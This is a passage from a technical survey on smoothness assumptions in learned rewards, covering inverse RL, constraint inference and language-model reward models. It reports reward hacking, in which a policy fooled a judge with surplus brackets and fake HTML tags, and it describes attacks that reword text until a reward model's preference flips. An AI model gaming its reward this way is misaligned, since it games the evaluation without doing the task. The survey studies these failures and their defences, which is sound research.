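The arrows contain no information about how states compare, because adding any function of the state to $E$ leaves them unchanged. The recovered reward is therefore $Q(s,a)$ plus an unknown offset for each state. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such an offset can change the optimal policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an offset of 0.1 in one state adds 10 to the discounted return of an agent that stays there forever.

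They remove the unknown offset by subtracting the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state, but this introduces another offset, because the reward now measures how much better an action is than a random one. Suppose that at the edge of the ledge, staying put has value 0 and stepping off has value −9.5. If random actions choose each half the time, staying earns $0 - (-4.75) = 4.75$ per step. On open ground, where every action is equally good, the agent earns nothing. An agent could collect a discounted total of 475 by standing at the edge forever. The soft advantage avoids this, since staying at the edge would earn almost exactly 0, but computing it requires an integral over all actions.

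Despite this problem, EnergyFlow succeeded 93.8% of the time on average across five simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy, 66.5% for NEAR and 61.7% for EBIL. However, Ji and colleagues describe their version of EBIL as adversarially trained, whereas Liu and colleagues designed EBIL to avoid adversarial training. On a real robot, EnergyFlow put a bottle in a box and opened a drawer every time. These scores are for the denoising policy, so they do not test the reward.

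Ji and colleagues tested the reward on two RoboMimic tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They trained new agents with SAC for 200,000 steps on different rewards. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the agents staying in common states. Agents trained on the centred energy did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own detailed reward. Adding a reward for completing the task worked best.

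This is a retraining test against a known reward, but in the original environment. It shows that the centred energy is a useful guide to these tasks, but not that its values match the simulator's reward, and Ji and colleagues do not report a distance between the two. The moments when the choice of action matters most, such as lining up the nut, may lie on the way to success. If so, the extra offset would do little harm.

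Agents succeeded at the nut task less often with more smoothing. Their success rate was 95% when the energy came from a noise level of about 0.010, 78% at 0.020 and 73% at 0.32. Besides denoising, EnergyFlow also smooths the energy by applying spectral normalisation to the layers that output it.

### Smoothness along a trajectory

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward for capture-the-flag between teams of small boats. The method clones a human player's strategy, plays it with increasing amounts of randomness, and assumes that more random games are worse. It then trains the reward $R(s)$ to have a higher total over the less random game in each pair.

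To make it smooth, they penalise its first and second differences along the games. For a trajectory of $n$ states, the penalty amounts to

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{n-1}\sum_t |R(s_{t+1}) - R(s_t)| + \frac{\lambda_2}{n-2}\sum_t |R(s_{t+2}) - 2R(s_{t+1}) + R(s_t)|,$$

with $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 20$. The first sum charges for any change, and the second for changes in the rate of change. The paper averages over both games in a pair.

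This differs from limiting the slope between neighbouring states. SPLASH keeps only one time step in 40, or one every four seconds, and a simulated boat can travel 6 metres in that time. If the penalty uses those samples, four consecutive states give the following values:

| Reward function | Boat's path | Steepest slope per metre | Rewards along the path | Mean first difference | Mean second difference |
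|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per metre | Full speed uphill | 1 | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Drops by 10 within 0.1 m | Stays on one side | 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops by 10 within 0.1 m | Crosses the drop | 100 | 0, 0, −10, −10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Drops by 10 over 6 m | Crosses the drop | 1.7 | 0, 0, −10, −10 | 3.3 | 10 |

A ledge in the learned reward adds to the penalty only if a game crosses it. Even then, the penalty is the same as for a gentle slope over which the reward changes by the same amount between two samples. A first-difference penalty also applies to a boat moving fast along a steady slope, but not to a stationary one. Durugkar and colleagues' penalty also measured change per step, but it did not include changes of up to 1.

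The penalty affects what the reward represents. One natural reward for this game is 1 at the moment of a capture and 0 otherwise, which gives a sequence such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A reward equal to the team's current lead gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which changes once instead of twice, so its penalty is half as large. SPLASH also has a term that pushes the reward at the end of a won game above its starting value. Both terms favour a reward that measures progress, and the learned reward rises when the team scores and falls when its opponents do.

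If the reward at each sample is a team's current lead, the total depends on when the team makes its captures as well as how many it makes. Over 100 samples, if two teams each win 1–0, one that scores at sample 10 collects about 90 and one that scores at sample 90 collects about 10. Rewarding only the change in the lead from one sample to the next would give both teams 1.

Crowley and colleagues compare the reward learned by SPLASH with a known one by plotting its predicted returns against the game's true returns, including for games better than any in training. The predictions deviate much less than those of D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks games by their randomness. But they rescaled the predictions to the range of the true returns, and SPLASH had already used the true score to discard misranked pairs of games, an advantage that D-REX did not have. Agreement on whole games also doesn't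 show that the reward is right in each state.

The only evidence for the smoothness penalty itself is a plot of one game. Removing any one of SPLASH's added components made the reward in that plot noisier or worse at tracking progress. The paper reports no policy trained on the learned reward. The real boats won one game, lost one and drew one, but they were running the strategy cloned from the human player.

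## Rewards that flip between similar states, and hard constraints

The ledge in the corridor was a single sharp drop in an otherwise smooth reward. Some rewards change sign between nearly identical states throughout the state space, and some tasks include a region that the agent must never enter, whatever the reward. For forbidden regions, several research groups keep the reward smooth and learn the boundary separately. This removes the conflict with smoothing, but the demonstrations still have to show where the boundary is.

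### A kernel that ties similar states together

Before neural networks became the usual way to represent a reward, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, modelled it as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Their method, GPIRL, describes each state by a vector of features $x$ and gives the rewards of two states the covariance

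$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \Lambda_{kk}\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2\Big).$$

This function is the kernel (the full version has a small correction that keeps the calculation stable). The number $\beta$ sets how widely rewards vary, and $\Lambda_{kk}$ is the weight of feature $k$. If two states agree on every heavily weighted feature, their rewards are almost perfectly correlated. GPIRL fits the rewards, $\beta$ and the weights together, so that the demonstrations are likely under the maximum-entropy model and the rewards are likely under the Gaussian process.

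With $\beta = 1$, a single feature of weight 1, and two states 0.1 apart, giving both states a reward of 1 lowers the log-probability by 0.5, while giving them 1 and −1 lowers it by about 200. For states 2 apart, the reductions are 0.9 and 1.2. Enough demonstrations can outweigh this penalty, so it is not a hard limit. GPIRL can also raise the feature's weight. At a weight of 400, rewards of 1 and −1 at states 0.1 apart lower the log-probability by only 1.2, but then the reward at one state is of little use for predicting the reward 0.1 away, anywhere along that feature.

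Functions drawn from this distribution have a mean squared slope of $\beta\Lambda_{kk}$ along feature $k$. GPIRL therefore learns how steep the reward should be along each feature, whereas a gradient penalty penalizes slope equally in every direction.

Levine and colleagues warn that the kernel is poorly suited to rewards that are constant over wide regions and change rapidly between them. They therefore pass each feature through a sigmoid with a learned centre and width before measuring distance. With a centre of 3 and a width of 0.1, moving from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the sigmoid from 0.27 to 0.73, while moving from 4 to 5 changes it by less than 0.0001. This stretches distances only where the reward jumps, as was necessary at the ledge in the corridor.

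Levine and colleagues tested it in Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid of scattered coloured objects. The features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. The reward is positive within 3 cells of one colour and 2 cells of another, negative within 3 cells of the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, policies trained on the learned reward did as well as policies trained on the true one, and the learned rewards also worked well in new random grids. Objectworld's reward jumps, but each jump happens at a fixed distance from a colour, so one sigmoid per feature can capture it.

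### Binaryworld

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduces Binaryworld, a benchmark without such thresholds. Each cell of a grid is randomly red or blue, and a state's features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

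If the rewards are set to 1 and −1, a block with four blue cells has a reward of 1. Nine other blocks differ from it in the colour of one cell. Five of them have five blue cells and a reward of −1, and the other four have three blue cells and a reward of 0. A learner that estimated the original block's reward by averaging these nearest neighbours would get −0.56 instead of 1. But two blocks that differ in eight of their nine cells can have the same reward, because both can have four blue cells.

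Yet the reward is not very steep. Changing one colour moves the features by a distance of 1 and the reward by at most 2, so the Lipschitz constant over all 512 possible blocks is 2. Halving the reward would lower the constant to 1 without changing the optimal policy. A Lipschitz limit therefore allows the true reward here, unlike at the ledge, where shrinking was uneven. However, one state's reward is a poor predictor of its neighbour's. If GPIRL raises the weights until neighbouring blocks are nearly independent, it has to learn the 512 rewards one at a time.

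Wulfmeier and colleagues generated demonstrations from the optimal policy with 30% random actions, and replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network with two hidden layers. They measured how much true return a policy loses by optimising the learned reward, both in the training grid and in new ones. The network did clearly better than GPIRL in both, though they plot the gap without tabulating it. With 128 demonstrations, GPIRL got the reward right for some blocks it had encountered and wrong for others it had not. They describe its reward map as "overall too smooth". The network's map was close to the true one, even though its training included weight decay, a mild form of smoothing.

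On Objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network needed more to match it. The smoothness assumption therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed where it was roughly correct, but increased it elsewhere.

The follow-up, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015), keeps a smooth kernel but applies it to learned features. One layer of Gaussian processes turns the nine colours into new features, and a second turns them into a reward. In the learned features, blocks with the same reward formed clusters that a smooth function can separate. With 128 demonstrations, this method recovered the Binaryworld reward more accurately than GPIRL and three methods with linear or margin-based rewards. GPIRL's policies were satisfactory in the training grid but much worse than the deep version's in new grids.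 The comparison did not include Wulfmeier and colleagues' network.

These are early results on small grids with known dynamics. Neural networks have since become the standard way to represent the reward, as in the adversarial methods above, and later work on these benchmarks has focused more on speed. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) avoids the repeated policy calculations of maximum-entropy methods by solving for the reward analytically, and reports a speed-up of up to several orders of magnitude on Objectworld.

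### A known reward plus a learned prohibition

A forbidden region calls for a different approach. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and a model of the environment that contains no prohibitions. They then ask which prohibitions would best explain the demonstrations. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

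$$P_C(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \quad \text{if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and 0 otherwise},$$

where $C$ is the set of forbidden states, actions or features and $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R}$ over the routes that avoid it. Forbidding something removes routes and makes all the remaining ones more probable. The best $C$ removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

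Suppose the model without prohibitions assigns probabilities of 60% to a shortcut, 38% to a detour and 2% to a very long route, and every demonstrator takes the detour. Forbidding the shortcut raises the detour's probability to $0.38/0.40 = 95\%$, and forbidding the long route too raises it to 100%. Unless something limits the prohibitions, the method would therefore forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

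Scobee and Sastry therefore add one prohibition at a time, and stop when the next one would reduce the divergence between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a threshold. In this example the first prohibition reduces it by 0.92 and the second by 0.05, so with their threshold of 0.1 the method would forbid only the shortcut. It would do the same even if the long way really were forbidden.

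This happened in their 9 × 9 grid. From 100 demonstrations, the method found prohibitions on a state, an action and a feature, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever do. They also divided a floor into one-foot cells and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The reward came from earlier recordings in the empty space. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three free cells as forbidden. A lower threshold could have added the missing cells, at the risk of more false ones. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments with random transitions.

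A robot's states can't all be checked one by one, so *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) trains a classifier $\zeta(s,a)$ whose output is near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The method alternates between training a policy on the known reward under the current constraint and updating the classifier. Each update raises $\zeta$ along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the policy's. An extra term pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 to keep the number of forbidden pairs small.

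In one experiment, the four-legged ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and the hidden constraint barred it from going further back than $x = -3$. Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert, and so did a version of GAIL that added $\log \zeta$ to the known reward. Anwar and colleagues then reused each learned constraint for an ant with two disabled legs and for a point-like robot rewarded for circling at a radius of 10. Only the agents using the constraint from their own method reached expert level. The GAIL constraint prevented violations, but agents using it earned less than agents that ignored the constraint, apparently because it forbade too much. The term that favours few prohibitions may explain the difference, but the paper's ablations do not remove it.

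The retraining test succeeded, but it does not test the boundary's position precisely. A barrier at $x = -3$ cuts off 40% of the circle. A learned barrier at $x = -2$ would have cut off 44%, which might have made little difference to the return.

### What the split solves

Learning the prohibition separately resolves the conflict with smoothness. Let $c(x)$ be the signed distance past the ledge, negative on the safe side, and let the constraint forbid every state where $c(x) > 0$. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the learned reward needed a slope of 100 to reproduce the drop at the ledge. The threshold creates the sharp boundary, so the constraint can still separate states a millimetre apart, and a gradient penalty on $c$ need not move the edge.

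The advantage depends on applying the threshold, but Anwar and colleagues limit the average of $1 - \zeta$. If $\zeta$ were a sigmoid of $-c$, this value would be 0.475 at a point 0.1 before the edge and 0.525 at a point 0.1 beyond it. An agent constrained only by the average would hardly distinguish the two points, so the classifier would have to become steep again to separate them.

The known reward also has to be correct. If it overstates how attractive the shortcut is to the expert, the method will account for the expert's detour by inferring a constraint that doesn't exist.

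### How well safe demonstrations locate an edge

Suppose the known reward rises steadily towards $x = 10$, and the expert walks to 7.3 and stops. Only a barrier at 7.3 explains this. If the reward peaks at 5, the expert stops at 5, and a barrier could be anywhere beyond that point or not exist. We can therefore locate a barrier from a demonstration when the expert would have gained reward by going past it.

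Optimal control expresses this through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. At a constrained optimum, the constraint can push back against the reward only where the trajectory touches the boundary. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use these conditions to find the position of a barrier from one expert trajectory. They assume a known reward and learn the dynamics from the same trajectory. For comparison they ran ICSDICE, an earlier method that compares how often expert and non-expert data visit each state, and which also received non-expert trajectories:

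| Robot | True position | KKT conditions | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Both methods were given that the barrier was a straight line at some value of $x$ and had to estimate only that value, yet three of the four estimates are off by about 1 or more. On the ant, ICSDICE's barrier would let the robot go almost a full unit into the forbidden region. The KKT barrier is off by nearly as much in the other direction, so it would exclude part of the allowed region. Zhang and colleagues link the KKT error to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

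Even unlimited safe demonstrations can leave the boundary of a learned constraint in the wrong place. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish states where failure has happened from the larger set where failure has become inevitable. A car heading for a tree enters the larger set once it can no longer brake or steer away. An expert who never fails avoids both sets, so their behaviour is the same whichever set is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues prove that, with a slightly random expert and an ideal classifier, one round of constraint learning recovers the larger set.

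That set depends on the dynamics. If the car can only brake, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so the learned edge at that speed is 10 metres before the tree. With brakes twice as strong, the car would need only 5 metres, and the old constraint would forbid safe driving. With brakes half as strong, it would need 20 metres, and the old constraint would allow a crash. AIRL has the same kind of problem when a shaping term from the old environment gets into its reward.

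### Failures, near misses and queries

Failed demonstrations provide evidence from the low-reward side of the boundary. Lee, Choi and Oh point out that most IRL methods lack information near low-reward regions because experts avoid them. Their Gaussian-process method also learns from demonstrations of what not to do. A recorded crash can show where the tree is if the record marks the moment of failure. A single failure label for the whole trajectory is much less informative, since the mistake could be anywhere along it.

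Near misses at different speeds can help a learner distinguish the tree from the braking distance. At 1 metre per second, the same car stops within 10 centimetres, so a driver who creeps up to the tree shows that almost all the ground in front of it is safe. The learner could then infer that the earlier 10-metre margin came from the speed. Demonstrations under several dynamics should help for the same reason, as they did in identifying rewards for altered environments.

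Queries can be far more efficient than waiting for such cases. Suppose safe visits fall at random along the 10 metres before an edge. After 99 visits, the closest one is on average 10 centimetres away, and the visits alone don't determine how much further is safe. If an expert can say whether a given position is allowed, seven questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow the 10 metres to about 8 centimetres. A boundary in two or three dimensions needs many such points, unless the learner assumes that the boundary is smooth.

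Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, make that assumption. They model the constraint as a Gaussian process whose zero level is the edge. Instead of asking about individual positions, they ask for demonstrations between chosen start and goal points:

1. Draw several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process.
2. On the edge of each one, find the point where the process is most uncertain.
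3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path should bend around that point.
4. Record the demonstration, find where it touches the obstacle, and update the process with the position and direction of the edge there.

With chosen queries, the method classified 2,500 positions as safe or unsafe more accurately than with random starts and goals. On one complicated obstacle for a wheeled robot, accuracy was 99.56% with chosen queries and 94.92% with random ones, or 11 errors compared with 127. The improvement was mainly near the obstacle's edge. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, accuracy was 99.19% with chosen queries and 94.23% with random ones. In these simulations an optimiser produced the demonstrations, which were all safe, so they followed the obstacle's edge more precisely than a person's would.

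Experts with different goals can supply some of this variety without queries, because the same boundary limits their routes in different places. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer shared constraints and individual preferences together from such a group in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Simulated violations

A learner can also produce its own unsafe examples in simulation. If a route earns more reward than an optimal expert's, it must break some constraint, or the expert would have taken it. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies this rule to robot tasks by simulating random inputs and treating any trajectory that scores better than the demonstrated one as a violation.

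Zhang and colleagues use the same idea when they don't know the shape of the constraint. They add noise to the expert's actions over a short stretch, simulate the result with their learned dynamics, and add an estimate of the return available from the final state. Without that estimate, a reckless move could look better because its bad consequences come later. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, they treat the noisy stretch as an example of unsafe behavior. This rule is exact only if the expert is optimal and the models are perfect. Otherwise, a higher total may just mean that the expert made a mistake.

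A better route also contains at least one violation, but the route alone doesn't reveal which step it is. Zhang and colleagues raise the average of $c$ over the whole stretch, which can move safe steps just before the edge closer to being classed as forbidden. The expert's data counteract this only where the expert went.

The researchers tested the method in four two-dimensional mazes with obstacles of different shapes. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE had extra data that could include violations. For this comparison, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so the overlap reflects how well each method located the forbidden region more than how well it estimated the region's size.

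They then planned new routes with the learned constraints. Averaged over the four mazes, agents spent 7.5% of their time inside the true forbidden regions, compared with 18.1% for ICSDICE. A planner that knew the true regions still spent 2.8% of its time in them, because its controller cut corners. Simulated violations made the learned boundary considerably more accurate, but most of the remaining violations came from errors in locating it.

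### Forbidden or only expensive

Even knowing exactly where the reward drops does not show whether crossing the ledge is forbidden or only penalised. An almost optimal expert hardly ever crosses it, so a hard constraint fits the demonstrations about as well as the true reward does. If a new building makes the shortcut worth 20, twice the drop in reward, crossing is better under the true reward, but an agent with the hard constraint will stay where it is.

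The limits of the split are clearer in Binaryworld. Blocks with five blue cells are undesirable but not forbidden, and demonstrators who act randomly 30% of the time will sometimes enter them. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it, so it could not mark those blocks as forbidden.

Queries could settle the question at the ledge by varying what the expert gains from crossing. If the expert stays back when the shortcut is worth 5 but crosses when it is worth 20, the drop is between 5 and 20. If the expert never crosses, the largest gain offered is only a lower limit on the drop.

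## Reward models for language: small edits that should change the score

In Binaryworld, changing one cell can reverse the reward. In text, changing one word can do the same. Chatbot developers often learn a reward from people's choices. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks the better one. A reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number $R(x,y)$ for answer $y$, then trains to make these choices likely under the Bradley–Terry model:

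$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The maximum-entropy model of IRL predicts the same thing for an expert who chooses once between two options, so the two methods are closely related. The main difference is that the annotator judges finished answers instead of acting. Some ambiguity remains here too, because adding any function of the prompt to $R$ changes no prediction. Developers usually freeze the reward model and train the chatbot on it, much as in a retraining test, but without knowing the true reward. If the chatbot finds bad answers that score well, they call it reward hacking.

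### How far apart are two answers?

Suppose someone asks about mixing cleaning products, and the candidate answers are:

- "It is not safe to mix bleach with ammonia."
- "It is safe to mix bleach with ammonia."
- "Never combine ammonia and bleach."

The first and third answers deserve the same score, and the second deserves the opposite score. But if we count inserted, deleted and replaced words, the first answer is one edit from the second and eight from the third. A Lipschitz limit strict enough to keep the two correct answers within 0.1 of each other would allow a difference of only $0.1/8 = 0.0125$ between the safe answer and the dangerous one.

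Distance can instead be measured between embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text. This helps only if the model places "safe" and "not safe" far apart. Distance in meaning would be ideal, but measuring it requires much of the understanding that the reward model is supposed to learn. As in the corridor example, the choice of metric determines which reward differences smoothing removes.

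### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a gradient penalty to the chatbot's training. If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, they maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the strength of the penalty. This gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights, not the reward model's inputs. The reward model stays frozen and exactly as steep as before. What changes is which answers the policy settles on.

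The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, however sharp the peak, so the penalty has an effect there only because training noise moves the weights off the top. If one weight varies around the top with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared gradient is 0.01 for a peak of curvature 1 and 1 for a peak of curvature 10, so the penalty favours the flatter peak.

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a gradient penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They also tested "reference resets", which periodically move the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, and which they argue flatten the solution indirectly. In AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 nano preferred to a reference answer.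 GPT-4.1 nano also supplied the training preferences. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small language model acting as judge provided the reward, and the score is the true accuracy.

| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
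| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the smaller GSM8K policy learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

Gradient regularisation did not always do best. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm pipeline with a more accurate reward model, resets did slightly better (42.4% against 40.2%). In single-seed runs on a summarisation task, gradient regularisation at its best strength won 58.4% of comparisons. Their main table for that task gives 62.2% for a KL penalty and 78.1% for resets, though the runs may have differed in other settings.

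In the summarisation task, a separate reward model replaced the annotators, so the "true" reward is known. Stronger gradient regularisation lowered the trained reward model's error on the policy's own answers, sometimes below its level at the start of training. This is direct evidence that the policy moved towards answers that the trained reward model scored more accurately.

### When the true reward is not Lipschitz

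To explain this, Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward is Lipschitz in the action, which here is the whole answer. Call a pair of answers sharp if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but the reward model's scores differ by more than $K$. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L$, the true scores differ by at most $L\delta$, so for $K > L\delta$ the reward model must be exaggerating. Its Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

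$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 \, P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

With $L\delta = 0.5$, $K = 3$ and one pair in ten sharp, the excess is at least 0.022. For policies that add Gaussian noise to a continuous action, a further step connects flatness in the policy's weights to having few sharp pairs. Text is discrete, so for language models the argument is only an analogy.

Now suppose the true scores of the first two bleach answers are 2 and −2, and that the answers count as close. $L\delta$ must then be at least 4, so a gap of 3 is no longer evidence of a mistake. If we kept $L\delta$ at 0.5, a reward model that scored both answers perfectly would look faulty. A model that gave both the same score would have no sharp pair here, but its excess loss on this pair would be 0.60.

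Even when the assumption holds, the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error, so removing sharp pairs removes one source of error without making the rest of the reward accurate. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but wrong maximum, and that in mathematics the true reward might be nonzero for only one answer. They suggest measuring distance in a semantic space, such as the language model's hidden states, but did not test whether the true reward is Lipschitz there.

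The benefit doesn't seem to depend on the assumption. Changing one digit makes a correct GSM8K answer wrong, yet gradient regularisation raised the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% when a fixed rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers. The unregularised policy had concentrated on the formatting part of the reward, so steadier training may be the better explanation.

On the hardest group of questions in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 16.2% with gradient regularisation and to 14.3% without it. These results give no sign that a preference for flat regions pushes the policy away from precise answers, which a small change can ruin, and towards vague ones.

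### Scores that change under harmless rewording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) test reward models for the opposite fault, changing their ranking of answers when nothing important has changed. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and altered them in 28 ways that should preserve the ranking, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Swapping the formats of the right and wrong mathematical answers cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

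*reWordBench* also tries a remedy, which amounts to smoothing by meaning. Given an answer $y$ with human score $s$ and an automatic paraphrase $\tilde y$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, accuracy changed as follows:

| Type of question | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, smoothed | Altered pairs, standard | Altered pairs, smoothed |
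|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Smoothing made the models more stable but less accurate on the original pairs in every category. The loss on Chat Hard, where the pairs differ subtly, most strongly suggests that smoothing can make a model miss small edits that should change the score. Wu and colleagues note that the original scores may partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark's quirks, in which case some of the loss is harmless. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose training data for a chatbot, a language-model judge preferred the smoothed model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

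Errors in the paraphrases are another possible cause. Suppose the training data contain both bleach answers, scored 1 and −1, and the paraphraser always drops the "not". Minimising the two squared errors plus the penalty gives scores of $\pm 1/(1+2\alpha)$, or about ±0.05 at $\alpha = 10$. If the paraphraser makes this mistake once in a hundred times, the scores are about ±0.83, so the usefulness of the penalty depends on how reliably the paraphraser preserves meaning.

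A reward model's input gradient can show where the model is fragile. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds the words whose embeddings have the largest reward gradients, uses GPT-4o to reword the text there, and repeats until the model's preference flips. Penalising that gradient might block such attacks, but the reward should also be steep at words like "not", because adding or removing one can reverse a sentence's meaning.

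However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that preferences persisted under paraphrasing when the answers differed in how well they met a particular user's needs.

### Errors that barely change the score

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model barely changing its score when a small edit makes an answer wrong. The correct answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

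The benchmark contains 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety, with a right and a wrong answer to each. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and for code and mathematics they chose one correct and one incorrect attempt by the same model. They then produced every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In "hard" comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in "easy" ones the right answer does.

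| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in 2024 (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |

The second row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), so the below-chance hard score from 2024 is out of date. The newer model still gets about one in seven same-style comparisons wrong. The same paper reduced the style bias of a different reward model, which has 9 billion parameters. Its hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% and its easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. Normal accuracy barely moved (70.6% to 71.2%), so learning to ignore style did not make the model much better at noticing errors.

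In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to list the differences between two answers and label each one material or immaterial before judging the answers. These labels replace a fixed distance between answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model averages 76.1% on RM-Bench, below the newer Skywork model.

Formal mathematics is an extreme case, because a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and a tiny edit can change the result. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 52% of the cases with minimal variations, and GPT-5.2 correctly judged 40%. Newer versions of both models have since been released. There is little reason to learn a smooth substitute for a checker when one is available.

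### Measuring both failures together

A reward model can give stable scores when text is rephrased and still miss edits that should change the score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two models that score mathematical reasoning step by step. Rephrasing changed most scores by less than 0.1, but many chains of reasoning with invented steps also kept high scores. The wording of the instruction can also affect whether a model detects a small edit that matters. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) asked five reward models to rank near-identical texts describing acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They ranked 96% to nearly 100% of the pairs correctly when the instruction matched the task, but between 39% and 89% with a less suitable template.

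In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train against both faults at once. A language model rewrites answers to improve or damage one relevant quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. The reward model also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Both bleach answers are equally useless as replies to a question about the capital of Peru, so the tie label discourages the model from rewarding style but doesn't teach it that "not" is unimportant. For a small score difference $\Delta$, the tie loss exceeds its minimum by about $\Delta^2/8$, so it acts as a smoothing penalty on the chosen pairs.

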